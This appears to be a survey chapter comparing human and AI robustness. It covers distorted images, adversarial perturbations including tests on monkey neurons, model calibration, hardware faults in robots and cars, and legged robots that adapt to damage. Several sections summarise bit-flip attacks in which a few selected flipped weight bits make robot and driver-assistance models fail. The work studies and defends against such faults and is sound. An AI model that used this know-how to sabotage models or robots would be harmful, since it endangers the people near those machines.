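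Part of this progress may have come from practice on the test distortions. Images on the web include noise, blur and compression, so a network trained on hundreds of millions of them was probably trained on similar damage. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 networks and 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

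The best network did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and far better on the other three. People beat every network on the strongest version of one distortion, which redraws the picture in bent vertical lines. Most networks also did worse than people on the mosaics, so only the best networks matched human performance.

Much of the networks' drop in performance still came from unfamiliarity with the distortions. One large network scored 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the images with stickers. After training on those distortions, it scored 80.6% and 67.4%.

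Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a system degrades gracefully. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 data, grouping distortions by how hard people found them. They concluded that people's accuracy declines slowly and consistently across kinds of distortion, while networks do very well on some kinds and fail catastrophically on others. The grouping favours people, because distortions count as equally severe when people find them equally hard. People did not reliably beat guessing in 11 of the 65 conditions.

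### Current models and a longer look

Current vision-language models answer questions about an image instead of choosing from a fixed list of objects. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 of these models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, with 153 people. The study varied how long people could look at the images and whether they read the question first, but it didn't distort the images. The main test had 960 two-choice questions. The table gives the accuracy of the people who took this test online.

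| How long people saw the image | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who had only a glimpse and read the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. The networks' lead in the 2021 study may therefore be partly due to its 200-millisecond limit. Limited time is less likely to explain the LAION-C results, because people had 2.5 seconds.

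The display also limited people's scores. The questions that strong models got right and most people got wrong came mainly from three benchmarks, and many of those questions probably depended on details too small to see on a fixed-size screen.

The best networks probably now match people's average accuracy at naming objects in distorted images. It is less clear how the newest vision-language models compare with people on harder questions about such images. LAION-C tested only object categories, and the two chat models it included, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. A model's accuracy on clear images doesn't answer the question either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 kinds of corruption in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

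Tests of these models can also make them look more robust than they are. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports that some models shrink every image to a fixed size, which removes most of the blur or noise added by the experimenter. If a model shrinks an image from 1,344 pixels across to 336 by averaging, each new pixel combines 16 old ones, and independent noise falls to a quarter (1/√16) of its original strength. The experimenter may then credit the model with resisting noise that the resizing removed.

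### Changes calculated to cause an error

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. The attacker works out how each pixel affects the answer, then changes every one slightly in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. This is the image equivalent of targeted damage to a network's weights.

A simple example shows why this works so much better than random noise. Suppose a unit adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +w or −w. If every value changes by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by √n × εw. If every value changes in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by nεw. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the selected change has √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of a typical random change of the same size.

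Researchers often measure the size of a perturbation by squaring the change in each value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white has a size of √3, or about 1.73, because the pixel's three colour values each change by 1. A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, changes each value by about 1/388, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

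Perturbations designed for networks can sway people too. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that people made more mistakes on altered images flashed for less than a tenth of a second. But Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* that those changes had a size of 48.7. Above a size of about 20, an attacker could fool people just by pasting another object into the picture.

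Veerabadran and colleagues reported a subtler effect in 2023. They showed people two slightly altered copies of a picture, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither looked like one. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps on the 256-step scale. Influencing a forced choice is a much weaker effect than making somebody see a cat.

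### Attacking neurons in a monkey

Guo and colleagues tested living neurons more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps to identify objects. Nobody knows a neuron's connections well enough to calculate which image perturbation would change its response most, so they trained a network to predict each site's response. Over six days, they repeatedly calculated the perturbations that should change these predictions most, showed the altered images to the monkey, and used the recordings to improve the network.

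They then compared the sites with units near the end of image classifiers. For each site or unit, they divided the change in its response by how much the response normally varied from one image to another. Units in an ordinary classifier were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. But the neurons were slightly more sensitive than units in two classifiers with adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images.

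The monkey's neurons are probably more sensitive than these measurements suggest, because the perturbations came from an imperfect model. As the model improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of perturbations of size 1 grew 2.7-fold. When people compared images with and without perturbations of this size, they were right about whether the two were identical only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

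Larger perturbations, with an average size of about 4, could make a site respond as strongly to its least preferred kind of image as to its most preferred. Random noise had a much smaller effect than a calculated perturbation of the same size, so earlier experiments that relied on random changes would have missed most of this sensitivity.

These results undermine the belief that brains are immune to adversarial perturbations, at least at individual recording sites. The monkey only had to look at the images, so the results don't show whether it would have mistaken one object for another. Guo and colleagues suggest that object recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain corrects the disturbance by combining the responses of many neurons. Random variation in those responses may also help the brain resist perturbations, since *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of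 Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that similar randomness makes artificial networks more resistant to them.

A network that resists changes chosen to fool it may still be vulnerable to random ones. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, networks with stronger adversarial training performed worse on randomly distorted images, and rotating an image by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

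### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

A person and a network can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the images. If they agree on 84% instead, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

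In the 2021 study, people's errors matched other people's much better than they matched networks' errors. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five sets of images, but not on the 12 sets where the best networks beat people.

The networks' errors resembled one another more closely, especially if the networks had trained on the same images. On sketches, error consistency was 0.74 between two networks with different designs but the same training images, compared with 0.44 between two with the same design but different training images. A second network is therefore a poor backup if it trained on the same images as the first, even if its design is different.

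Networks have become more accurate, but their errors still differ from people's. In LAION-C, Li and colleagues found that error consistency between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. They suspect that the best networks use clues that people ignore, such as the background. Xu and colleagues likewise found that no network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Their networks included CLIP and BLIP, which learn from images paired with text but are much older than current chat models.

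Some newer models make more human-like errors on undistorted images. Kang and colleagues tested models that process an image and a question together, as chat models do. These models' errors overlapped most with those of people who looked for as long as they liked. On average, this overlap was greater than the models' accuracy alone would predict.

### Confidence when the image is poor

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with low confidence, because somebody can check it or take a better picture. People's confidence falls as a visual task gets harder, but usually not far enough. In 1994, Baranski and Petrusic found that people making simple visual comparisons were underconfident when the comparisons were easy and overconfident when they were hard. Ovadia and colleagues reported in 2019 that image classifiers' confidence also became a worse guide to their accuracy as image corruption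 increased. These experiments used different tasks, so they can't show whether people or networks judge their own reliability better.

Current vision-language models are poor at predicting how much a degraded image will lower their accuracy. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 33 models to predict their accuracy under conditions such as blur, noise and low resolution. Nearly all the open models predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but 23 of 25 overestimated the drop. Many predicted zero accuracy, although guessing alone would have produced some correct answers on multiple-choice questions.

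With crowded images, by contrast, all 27 open models underestimated how much their counting accuracy would fall as the number of objects rose, and 22 of them predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 forecast the effects of blur, noise, compression and occlusion much better than the open models did. Even so, the average loss of other models predicted these two models' losses slightly better than their own forecasts did.

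A model's forecast may also suffer if it can't recognise what is wrong with an image. In *DistortBench* (2026), people identified over-smoothing, a side effect of removing noise, 83.3% of the time, while models averaged 26.2%. But few people judged each distortion, and they struggled with some other types, identifying white noise in only 6 of 16 attempts.

The probability that a model assigns to its own answer is a somewhat better warning of lost accuracy than the model's stated forecast. Kim and Moon tested this at lower resolutions in 16 models, allowing for how much accuracy other models lost. The change in a model's answer probability had an average correlation of 0.23 with its own loss of accuracy, compared with 0.13 for stated forecasts, which could be due to chance. The correlation for answer probabilities is still too weak to rely on them alone to judge how much a poor image is hurting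 a particular model.

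## Faults in the computer that controls a robot

Each movement a robot makes changes what its camera sees, which guides the next movement. Engineers call this a closed loop. An error can therefore affect later movements, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next. If a fault makes an arm stop a centimetre short of a cup, the next movement starts from the wrong place, but the camera shows the gap, so that movement may close it. The loop can correct a serious error, but it can also turn a slight one into a failed task.

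### How feedback shrinks or multiplies an error

Suppose a robot is a distance e from its intended path. Each step multiplies that distance by a and adds a new slip d, so the next distance is

a × e + d.

When a is below 1, the robot steers back towards its path. When a is above 1, each error leads to a larger one, perhaps because the robot has reached a position that its training did not cover. The table gives the distance after 100 steps.

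| What each step does to the existing error | A single slip of 1 mm | A slip of 1 mm at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% (a = 0.9) | almost 0 | 1 cm |
| Leaves it unchanged (a = 1) | 1 mm | 10 cm |
| Increases it by 5% (a = 1.05) | 13 cm | 2.6 m |

A momentary error in a calculation causes a single mistake, but a flipped bit in a stored weight usually persists and distorts every later decision. Feedback keeps the resulting error within limits but doesn't remove it. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) reports a similar difference in simulated drones. Bit flips in the camera image did little harm because they affected only one frame, while the network was more sensitive to flips in its weights, which it uses repeatedly.

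Many robots learn by imitating an expert's recorded movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the robot is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent this growth. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), it also helps if the robot carries out several planned movements before looking again.

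These results concern imperfect learning, but a hardware fault can push a robot into the same unfamiliar positions. Committing to several movements in advance also has a drawback when the hardware is faulty, because the robot can't correct a wrong sequence until its next sensor reading.

### Three flipped bits in a robot's model

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the weights of several such models, which were stored as 8-bit integers (INT8), and tested the models on simulated tabletop tasks. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, succeeded in 88% of 50 trials when undamaged and 80% after 300 random flips. After three selected flips, it failed all 50. On three other sets of tasks, between one and five selected flips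 reduced its success to 0 of 30.

Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors that compound over about 200 steps, since three flips changed each movement only modestly. The average change on recorded images was 0.105, but the undamaged model's typical movement was only 0.169 in the same units, so the average error was about 62% of a typical movement. An error that large could spoil a grasp without much compounding. The longest tasks failed after a single flip, which fits the explanation better, although the undamaged model completed only half of them.

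Random bit flips did little damage partly because the weights were stored as integers, which limits how far a flip can change a weight. In another version of OpenVLA with bfloat16 weights, ten or more random flips produced invalid numbers. Ten random flips have about a 48% chance (1 − (15/16)¹⁰) of hitting at least one top exponent bit. Such a hit can push later calculations beyond the format's range and leave the robot with no usable command.

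### Twenty trials on a real arm

Gao and colleagues also tested a model called π0.5 on a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl.

| Weights | Successes | Plausible range for the true success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| 100 random flips | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 100 selected flips | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |

The selected flips clearly did harm. If they had no effect, a gap as large as 14 to 0 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments.

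The result for random flips is much less certain. The arm did slightly better with them than without, almost certainly by luck. With 20 trials, the usual statistical test could detect a drop from the undamaged model's 14 successes only if random flips cut them to six or fewer. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse but not a moderate loss. Some of the simulations have the same weakness. In one task from a second simulator, successes fell from 14 to 10 out of 24 trials after 300 random flips, which could also be due to chance.

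For the trials on the real robot, a collaborator replaced the weights with the values that the bit flips would have produced, without flipping bits in the robot's memory. The trials therefore show the effect of the damage but not whether a hardware fault could cause it. Gao and colleagues also didn't match the random flips to the selected ones by layer or bit position, so some of the difference between their effects may come from hitting a sensitive layer rather than particular weights within it.

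### Models that build a movement in small steps

OpenVLA failed after a handful of selected flips, but π0.5 and its predecessor π0 failed only after about 100 to 300. Both π models use flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement over several small steps (ten for π0). At each step, the network estimates how the numbers should change and moves them part of the way.

They also declined more gradually. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 28 of 30 trials when undamaged, 20 after 30 selected flips, 9 after 100 and none after 300. After 300 random flips, it succeeded in 29.

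One possible reason is that later steps correct part of an earlier error. When Gao and colleagues changed the starting numbers, the final movement changed only 16% to 38% as much in π0 and 4% to 22% as much in π0.5. If each of ten steps removed a tenth of the remaining error, 35% (0.9¹⁰) would be left at the end, which is within the range for π0.

But this correction is probably too weak to be the whole explanation, because damaged weights add a new error at every step. Suppose ten equal errors would add up to 1 without correction. If each step removes a tenth of the error so far, they still add up to 0.65. Even the strongest shrinkage that Gao and colleagues measured would reduce the total error only roughly threefold, while π0 and π0.5 needed at least 20 times as many flips as OpenVLA. The most harmful flips come first and each further one adds less, which may account for some of the gap.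 The models also differ in other ways, and Gao and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

The number of flips also depends on the search used to find them. A less effective search needed about 1,000 flips to stop π0, and a better one might need fewer than 100.

### Protecting 3% of the weights

Because the most harmful flips were concentrated in a few layers, Gao and colleagues tested whether protecting a small part of a model would be enough. They made some weights impossible to alter and then selected new flips from the rest. With 3.1% of the weights protected, OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of trials after three selected flips and 60% after 100, compared with 90% when undamaged. With a random 3% protected instead, it succeeded in only 10% of trials (3 of 30) after three flips.

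Protecting the obvious weights, those that produce the movements, did not work in two models. In another version of OpenVLA, protecting the final part, which produces the movements, did not change how many bit flips it took to distort them badly. In π0, protecting 14% of the part that generates movements failed because flips elsewhere could still do harm. Protecting all the weights avoids this problem but would take about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory for a model with 7 billion weights.

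### Errors from running a chip at low voltage

Lowering a chip's voltage saves energy, which is useful in a battery-powered robot, but it also slows the circuits, and a circuit that doesn't finish in time gives a wrong result. The high bits of a number usually take longest to calculate, so they go wrong most often.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, simulated such errors in JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its planner, a language model with about 8 billion weights, divides a task such as making an iron sword into 5 to 20 subtasks. A controller with 61 million weights then looks at the scene and chooses each action, often hundreds per subtask.

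The planner was far more fragile than the controller. Success fell sharply when about 2 in 100 million of the bits the planner calculated were wrong, while the controller withstood errors until the rate reached about 1 in 10,000, or 5,000 times as high. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to how often each part runs. One bad plan can misdirect hundreds of actions, and the agent gets a new plan only if a subtask is still unfinished after 600 steps. The controller gets a new observation at every step, so it can correct its last mistake, and several different actions may be acceptable.

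Like many language models, the planner also contains a few exceptionally large values, which affect how it rescales all the others. In one example, a single error changed the average used for rescaling from 5.36 to 9.93. The controller's values were more even, and an error changed the measure of their spread only from 7.05 to 7.21. The planner also does about 50 times as much arithmetic per run, so there are more chances for an error to occur, which may explain part of the 5,000-fold gap.

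The controller's tolerance of errors depended on what the agent was doing. As the error rate rose, success dropped abruptly when the agent was collecting wood or stone, but gradually when it was obtaining chicken or wool. Cutting down a tree takes a precise series of blows, while chasing an animal always involves some improvisation. Even within the wood task, errors during the search for a tree only sent the agent on a detour, but errors during the chopping could prevent it from finishing.

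At 0.75 volts instead of the normal 0.9, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded. Replacing implausibly large results with zero restored success to 71% of its normal level on average. Also spreading out the planner's largest values, much as Liu and Chen did in language models, raised this to 97%. With these two measures and a voltage that varied with the controller's task, the agent used 40.6% less energy for computing with no drop in its success rate. The tests didn't include errors in stored weights, and failures may matter less in Minecraft than in the physical world, where an agent can't always try again.

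### Cars and drones

Most driving software has a perception stage that interprets the camera images, a planning stage that chooses a path, and a control stage that sets the steering, brakes and throttle. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran such software on a real embedded computer connected to a simulated road. Flipping one, three or five bits did the least harm in the perception stage and the most in the control stage, especially on sharp bends.

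In *CREATE*, the controller was the tougher part, but it was a neural network choosing among actions that were often equally good. The control stage in the driving software is instead a short calculation whose result goes straight to the steering and pedals. It issues 100 commands a second, so a correct command should soon replace a wrong one. But this type of controller keeps a running total of past errors, and a flip in that total could affect many later commands. Yuan and Kurdahi don't test this explanation.

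They also tested the software with missing camera frames, which can happen when data arrive too late to use. The table gives the share of successful drives in their handmade tests.

| Frames lost | Following a car | Sharp bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

The same fault can therefore look almost harmless or severe, depending on the manoeuvre, so a test drive spent mostly following another car would miss most of the danger.

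Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared random and selected damage to openpilot, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. They flipped two bits in the weights of its neural network during one-minute simulated drives.

| Damage | Too close to the car ahead | Left the lane | Hit the car ahead | Side collision |
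|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random bits at a random moment | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected bits at a random moment | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected bits at a risky moment | 42.3% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Random damage did no apparent harm in this comparison, but the random flips affected only sign bits. A real fault could also hit the more dangerous exponent bits, so the comparison understates the harm random damage can do. Choosing a risky moment for the damage added only a few collisions, but it shortened the average time to the first hazard from 6.5 seconds to 3.6.

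Earlier studies also found the late stages more fragile. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an error in one part of a self-driving system changed the final command. The rate was 20% for the part that follows the planned path, and 71% and 80% for two parts that process the resulting commands. Rates were lower in perception. In simulated drones, errors in any one part of the perception stage caused at most 3.6% of missions to fail, and the average failure rate for planning and control was more than twice that for perception.

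*MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) gives one reason why drones tolerate errors in perception. A drone's map divides the surrounding space into small cubes and marks each one as free or occupied. If a flipped bit marks one cube of a wall as free, the neighbouring cubes still show the wall. Hsiao and colleagues flipped one random bit per flight and made 100 flights for each part of the software. Faults in planning and control lengthened flights by up to 57.3% and lowered the success rate by up to 8%.

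### Freezing, drifting and confident wrong movements

A success rate doesn't measure how dangerous a failure is. A robot that stops halfway to a cup lowers the rate as much as one that swings its arm into a person.

Freezing is the easiest failure to detect. If a program crashes or hangs, it stops sending regular signals to a timer called a watchdog, which can then trigger a restart. Whether the pause is safe depends on the machine. A robot arm can often hold still, but a drone needs constant control to stay in the air. Wan and colleagues describe a slow vehicle that travels at 5.6 metres a second, takes 0.164 seconds to react and needs about 5 metres to stop. If its computer froze for one second before braking, the vehicle would travel another 5.6 metres, more than doubling its stopping distance.

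A drifting robot keeps working but wanders from its path or repeats steps. Feedback may bring it back, as it often did in the drone flights and in the Minecraft agent's search for trees. But the detour uses extra energy, and a drone whose flight takes 57% longer could run out of battery before it lands.

The most dangerous failure is often a smooth movement in the wrong direction, because nothing appears to be broken. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) warns that watchdogs may miss wrong outputs from a program that is still running. In openpilot, selected bit flips that made the car steer right took it out of its lane in every run, after an average of 1.3 seconds, which leaves a supervising driver little time to react.

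A fault can affect only one part of a robot's action. In tests on recorded images, Gao and colleagues found that three selected bit flips could reverse OpenVLA's gripper command on 99% of steps while barely changing the arm's movement. Such a robot would probably reach for an object normally but open its hand when it should close it, so a monitor that checked only the arm's path would not detect the fault.

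A wrong movement can hurt people even when feedback soon corrects it, as an incident with conventional flight software shows. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 in level flight pitched down without a command for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes US accident records. Airbus found that one type of flight-control computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran a particular version of its software. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that, in the worst case, the fault could have moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Investigators have so far named the software's design only as a possible factor in the incident.

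## Damage to a robot's body and sensors

A failed motor or a broken leg can keep a robot from moving correctly even if its computer works perfectly. Many animals cope with losing a leg within days or even immediately. Some robots can also keep walking with a damaged leg, either because they search for a gait that still works or because they were trained with simulated faults. Their success depends heavily on which joint fails and how.

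### How animals walk after losing a leg

In *Unsupervised learning reveals rapid gait adaptation after leg loss and regrowth*, Kane, Quinn and colleagues (2025) filmed how young tarantulas ran after they lost legs for the first time. A tarantula normally runs by alternating two sets of four legs. The experimenters made each spider shed two legs from the same set, the loss they expected to disrupt this gait most. The spiders adopted new gaits immediately and regained their normal speed within a day.

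Kane and colleagues found no evidence of gradual improvement, which would have suggested learning. Five of the spiders later regrew their legs, lost them again, and again recovered within a day. With so few spiders, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from experience.

Harvestmen, long-legged relatives of spiders, take slightly longer to recover from losing legs. In *Rapid recovery of locomotor performance after leg loss in harvestmen* (2020), Escalante, Badger and Elias compared groups of 21 to 24 animals. Losing a front leg on each side did not measurably slow the animals, but losing two legs on the same side did. Losing three legs cut their average speed by 40%. Two days later, every group's speed was statistically indistinguishable from normal, although a small deficit may have remained. Some animals had begun to walk on their second pair of legs, which they normally use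 for sensing.

*Leg amputation modifies coordinated activation of the middle leg muscles* (Owaki, Aonuma and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on crickets that suggests how a gait can change without learning. A cricket's two middle legs normally step alternately. When the researchers removed both close to the body, the muscles that used to lift them began to contract together, and the other four legs switched to a trot, in which diagonal pairs step together. When the crickets kept longer stumps, the four intact legs stayed close to their old pattern. Owaki and colleagues suggest that a built-in nerve connection makes the middle legs act together unless signals from load sensors in the legs override it. Amputation removes those signals, so losing the legs directly changes the coordination.

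Simple rules can reproduce much of this resilience. *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* describes a model in which each leg influences its neighbours. The model can cope with losing up to two legs, but losing a middle leg requires an extra rule that links the front and hind legs.

Dogs can also walk and run on three legs, and most adapt within weeks of an amputation. That time includes recovery from surgery, so it doesn't measure how much practice the dogs need.

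### Searching for a gait that still works

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits to try after it was damaged. They built the collection by simulating 40 million gaits on an undamaged robot, which took about two weeks. The program sorted the gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest of each type. Each leg's contact time could take five values, so there were 15,625 (5⁶) possible types, and the program found a gait for about 13,000 of them.

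After an injury, the robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed and updates its predictions for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the update after one test is

new prediction = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait),

where k is 1 for the tested gait and approaches 0 for very different ones. Suppose the robot expects 0.30 metres a second from a gait but measures only 0.05. A similar gait with a prediction of 0.29 and a k of 0.8 drops to 0.09. A very different gait with a prediction of 0.25 and a k of 0.1 drops only to about 0.23, so it now looks more promising. One failed test can therefore rule out many gaits that depend on the same broken leg. The search stops when a tested gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed the robot still predicts.

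Cully and colleagues ran 40 tests on the real robot in each condition. The table compares the median speeds of the gaits the robot found with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait, metres per second | Gait found by the search, metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
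| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to adapt to the four kinds of unrepaired damage. With two legs missing, it kept about half its undamaged speed. The same method helped an eight-joint robot arm adapt to 14 faults, usually in under 30 seconds.

The search doesn't require a diagnosis of the damage, but the collection must contain a gait that still works. The robot must also survive the failed attempts, which is easier for a low, six-legged robot than for a humanoid that could fall over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) criticises the method for its heavy computation and inability to handle unknown, changing terrain. Cully and colleagues did adapt a simulated robot to slopes, but the slope didn't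 change during the search.

### Training with simulated faults

Engineers prepare many recent robots for damage in simulation. They train a policy, a network that turns sensor readings into movement commands, while simulated joints fail at random. The policy also learns to infer the fault from recent readings, which is possible because a joint with a dead motor doesn't respond normally to commands. The robot can then change its gait without stopping to experiment.

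Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a policy for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. Heavy robots can't recover with the rapid steps that lighter ones use, so the policy also controls how often Kyon steps. The policy uses the last three sets of readings, taken 50 times a second. Using two sets instead of one helped a lot, but using more than two added little.

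In simulation, knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. Kyon often switched to walking on three legs after a knee lost power, whereas a leg with a failed hip joint could still help it balance. The real robot kept walking after its left rear knee lost power, but Gravina and colleagues tested it only on flat ground and don't give a success rate.

Training a robot's control policy with simulated faults may not help much unless the policy also has information about which joints are weak. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Zuo tested this in simulation by weakening up to eight of the 12 joints in a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. On flat ground, a policy without fault training scored 12.4 on their measure of walking performance. Fault training raised the score to 18.2, and adding an estimate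 of each joint's condition raised it to 36.1. For a simulated arm stacking cubes, the success rates under the same three conditions were 12.2%, 11.1% and 27.4%.

Despite these averages, the policy with joint estimates did not beat the policy without fault training in about 18% of the arm's damage conditions. In the walking robots, the simulated weakening of a joint reduced how far its target angle could move from a default position. A "fully disabled" joint was therefore held at its default angle, whereas a joint that loses power goes limp.

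In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) gave the Go2 a separate expert sub-network for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. A fault detector chooses the expert. Across 8,192 simulated robots, this design scored higher than a single network of comparable size in every faulty condition, especially with both hind legs disabled. In one demonstration, a real Go2 crossed rocky ground on three legs and dragged itself across flat ground with only its front legs. Turrisi and colleagues report no repeated trials on the real robot.

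Training an expert for every possible fault would take a lot of computation. A robot with twelve joints that can each go limp or lock has 24 possible single faults and 264 possible combinations of two. Turrisi and colleagues used about 4,000 simulated robots per condition, so covering every pair the same way would take over a million. A wrong diagnosis could also activate an expert trained for a different fault, much as a faulty router in a mixture-of-experts language model can send inputs to the wrong expert.

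### A humanoid with a limp knee

A two-legged robot has less margin for error. In *TOLEBI*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, under two kinds of joint failure, locking and loss of power. They then tested 4,096 simulated robots in each condition and counted a run as successful if the robot kept walking for at least 20 seconds.

| Failed joint | Success when locked | Success without power |
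|---|---|---|
| Hip, turning the leg | 91.9% | 97.5% |
| Hip, moving the leg sideways | 79.7% | 0% |
| Hip, swinging the leg forwards and back | 70.7% | 57.8% |
| Knee | 81.3% | 0% |
| Ankle, tilting the foot up and down | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| Ankle, tilting the foot sideways | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Average | 81.3% | 52.7% |

The average for power loss is a poor predictor of any one fault's effect. Losing power in the joint that tilts the foot sideways is almost harmless, but losing it in the knee always makes the robot fail. A locked knee can still bear weight like a stilt, whereas an unpowered one probably folds.

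Fault training can also make an undamaged robot worse. The undamaged robot succeeded in 98.9% of runs when trained without faults, but in only 52.4% when trained with faults from the start. Lee and colleagues raised the latter figure to 96.2% by training the policy to walk before introducing faults and by changing the rewards.

The real TOCABI walked on flat ground and went down 9 cm steps with a locked or unpowered joint, although its training had not included stairs. Lee and colleagues don't report how many attempts it made, so these demonstrations can't be compared with the simulated success rates.

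### A fault that training left out

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated trials on a real Go2 robot with an arm on its back. The arm makes balancing harder because the robot has to lean to reach distant objects. If the front right leg has failed, leaning forward and to the right puts weight on the leg least able to support it. The paper's control policy therefore estimates which joint is faulty and changes the lean. In simulation, it kept the robot upright in 81% of trials after a complete loss of power in one joint, compared with 29% for an ordinary controller.

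The real robot had to pick up an object from the ground and put it on a table. Its training had included weakened and unpowered joints but no locked ones. The table shows how often it placed the object successfully.

| Table height | Weakened joint | Joint without power | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 75 cm | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90 cm | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

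The robot still succeeded in most trials with the unfamiliar fault. Over all three heights, it succeeded in 39 of 60 trials with a locked joint and 47 of 60 with an unpowered one, a difference that could be due to chance. The two faults may also have been tested in different joints. In the demonstrations that Zhong and colleagues describe, the locked joint was in a calf and the unpowered one in a thigh, and calf faults were the hardest in simulation.

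Zhong and colleagues attribute the low success rate at 90 cm to caution, because the policy limits how far the robot leans. Caution can explain only some of the failures, since six of the 11 failures with a locked joint at that height were falls. The trials did not include an undamaged robot, so they can't show how much harder the faults made the task. Zhong and colleagues also tested only one faulty joint at a time.

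### Missing and false sensor readings

A broken sensor can be harder to handle than a broken motor, because the robot uses its sensors to find faults. If the sensor that measures a joint's angle froze, a healthy joint would appear locked. Feedback could make the error worse, because Kyon's motor controllers push harder the further a joint seems to be from its target angle. If the reading froze before reaching the target, the motor would keep pushing even after the joint had passed it.

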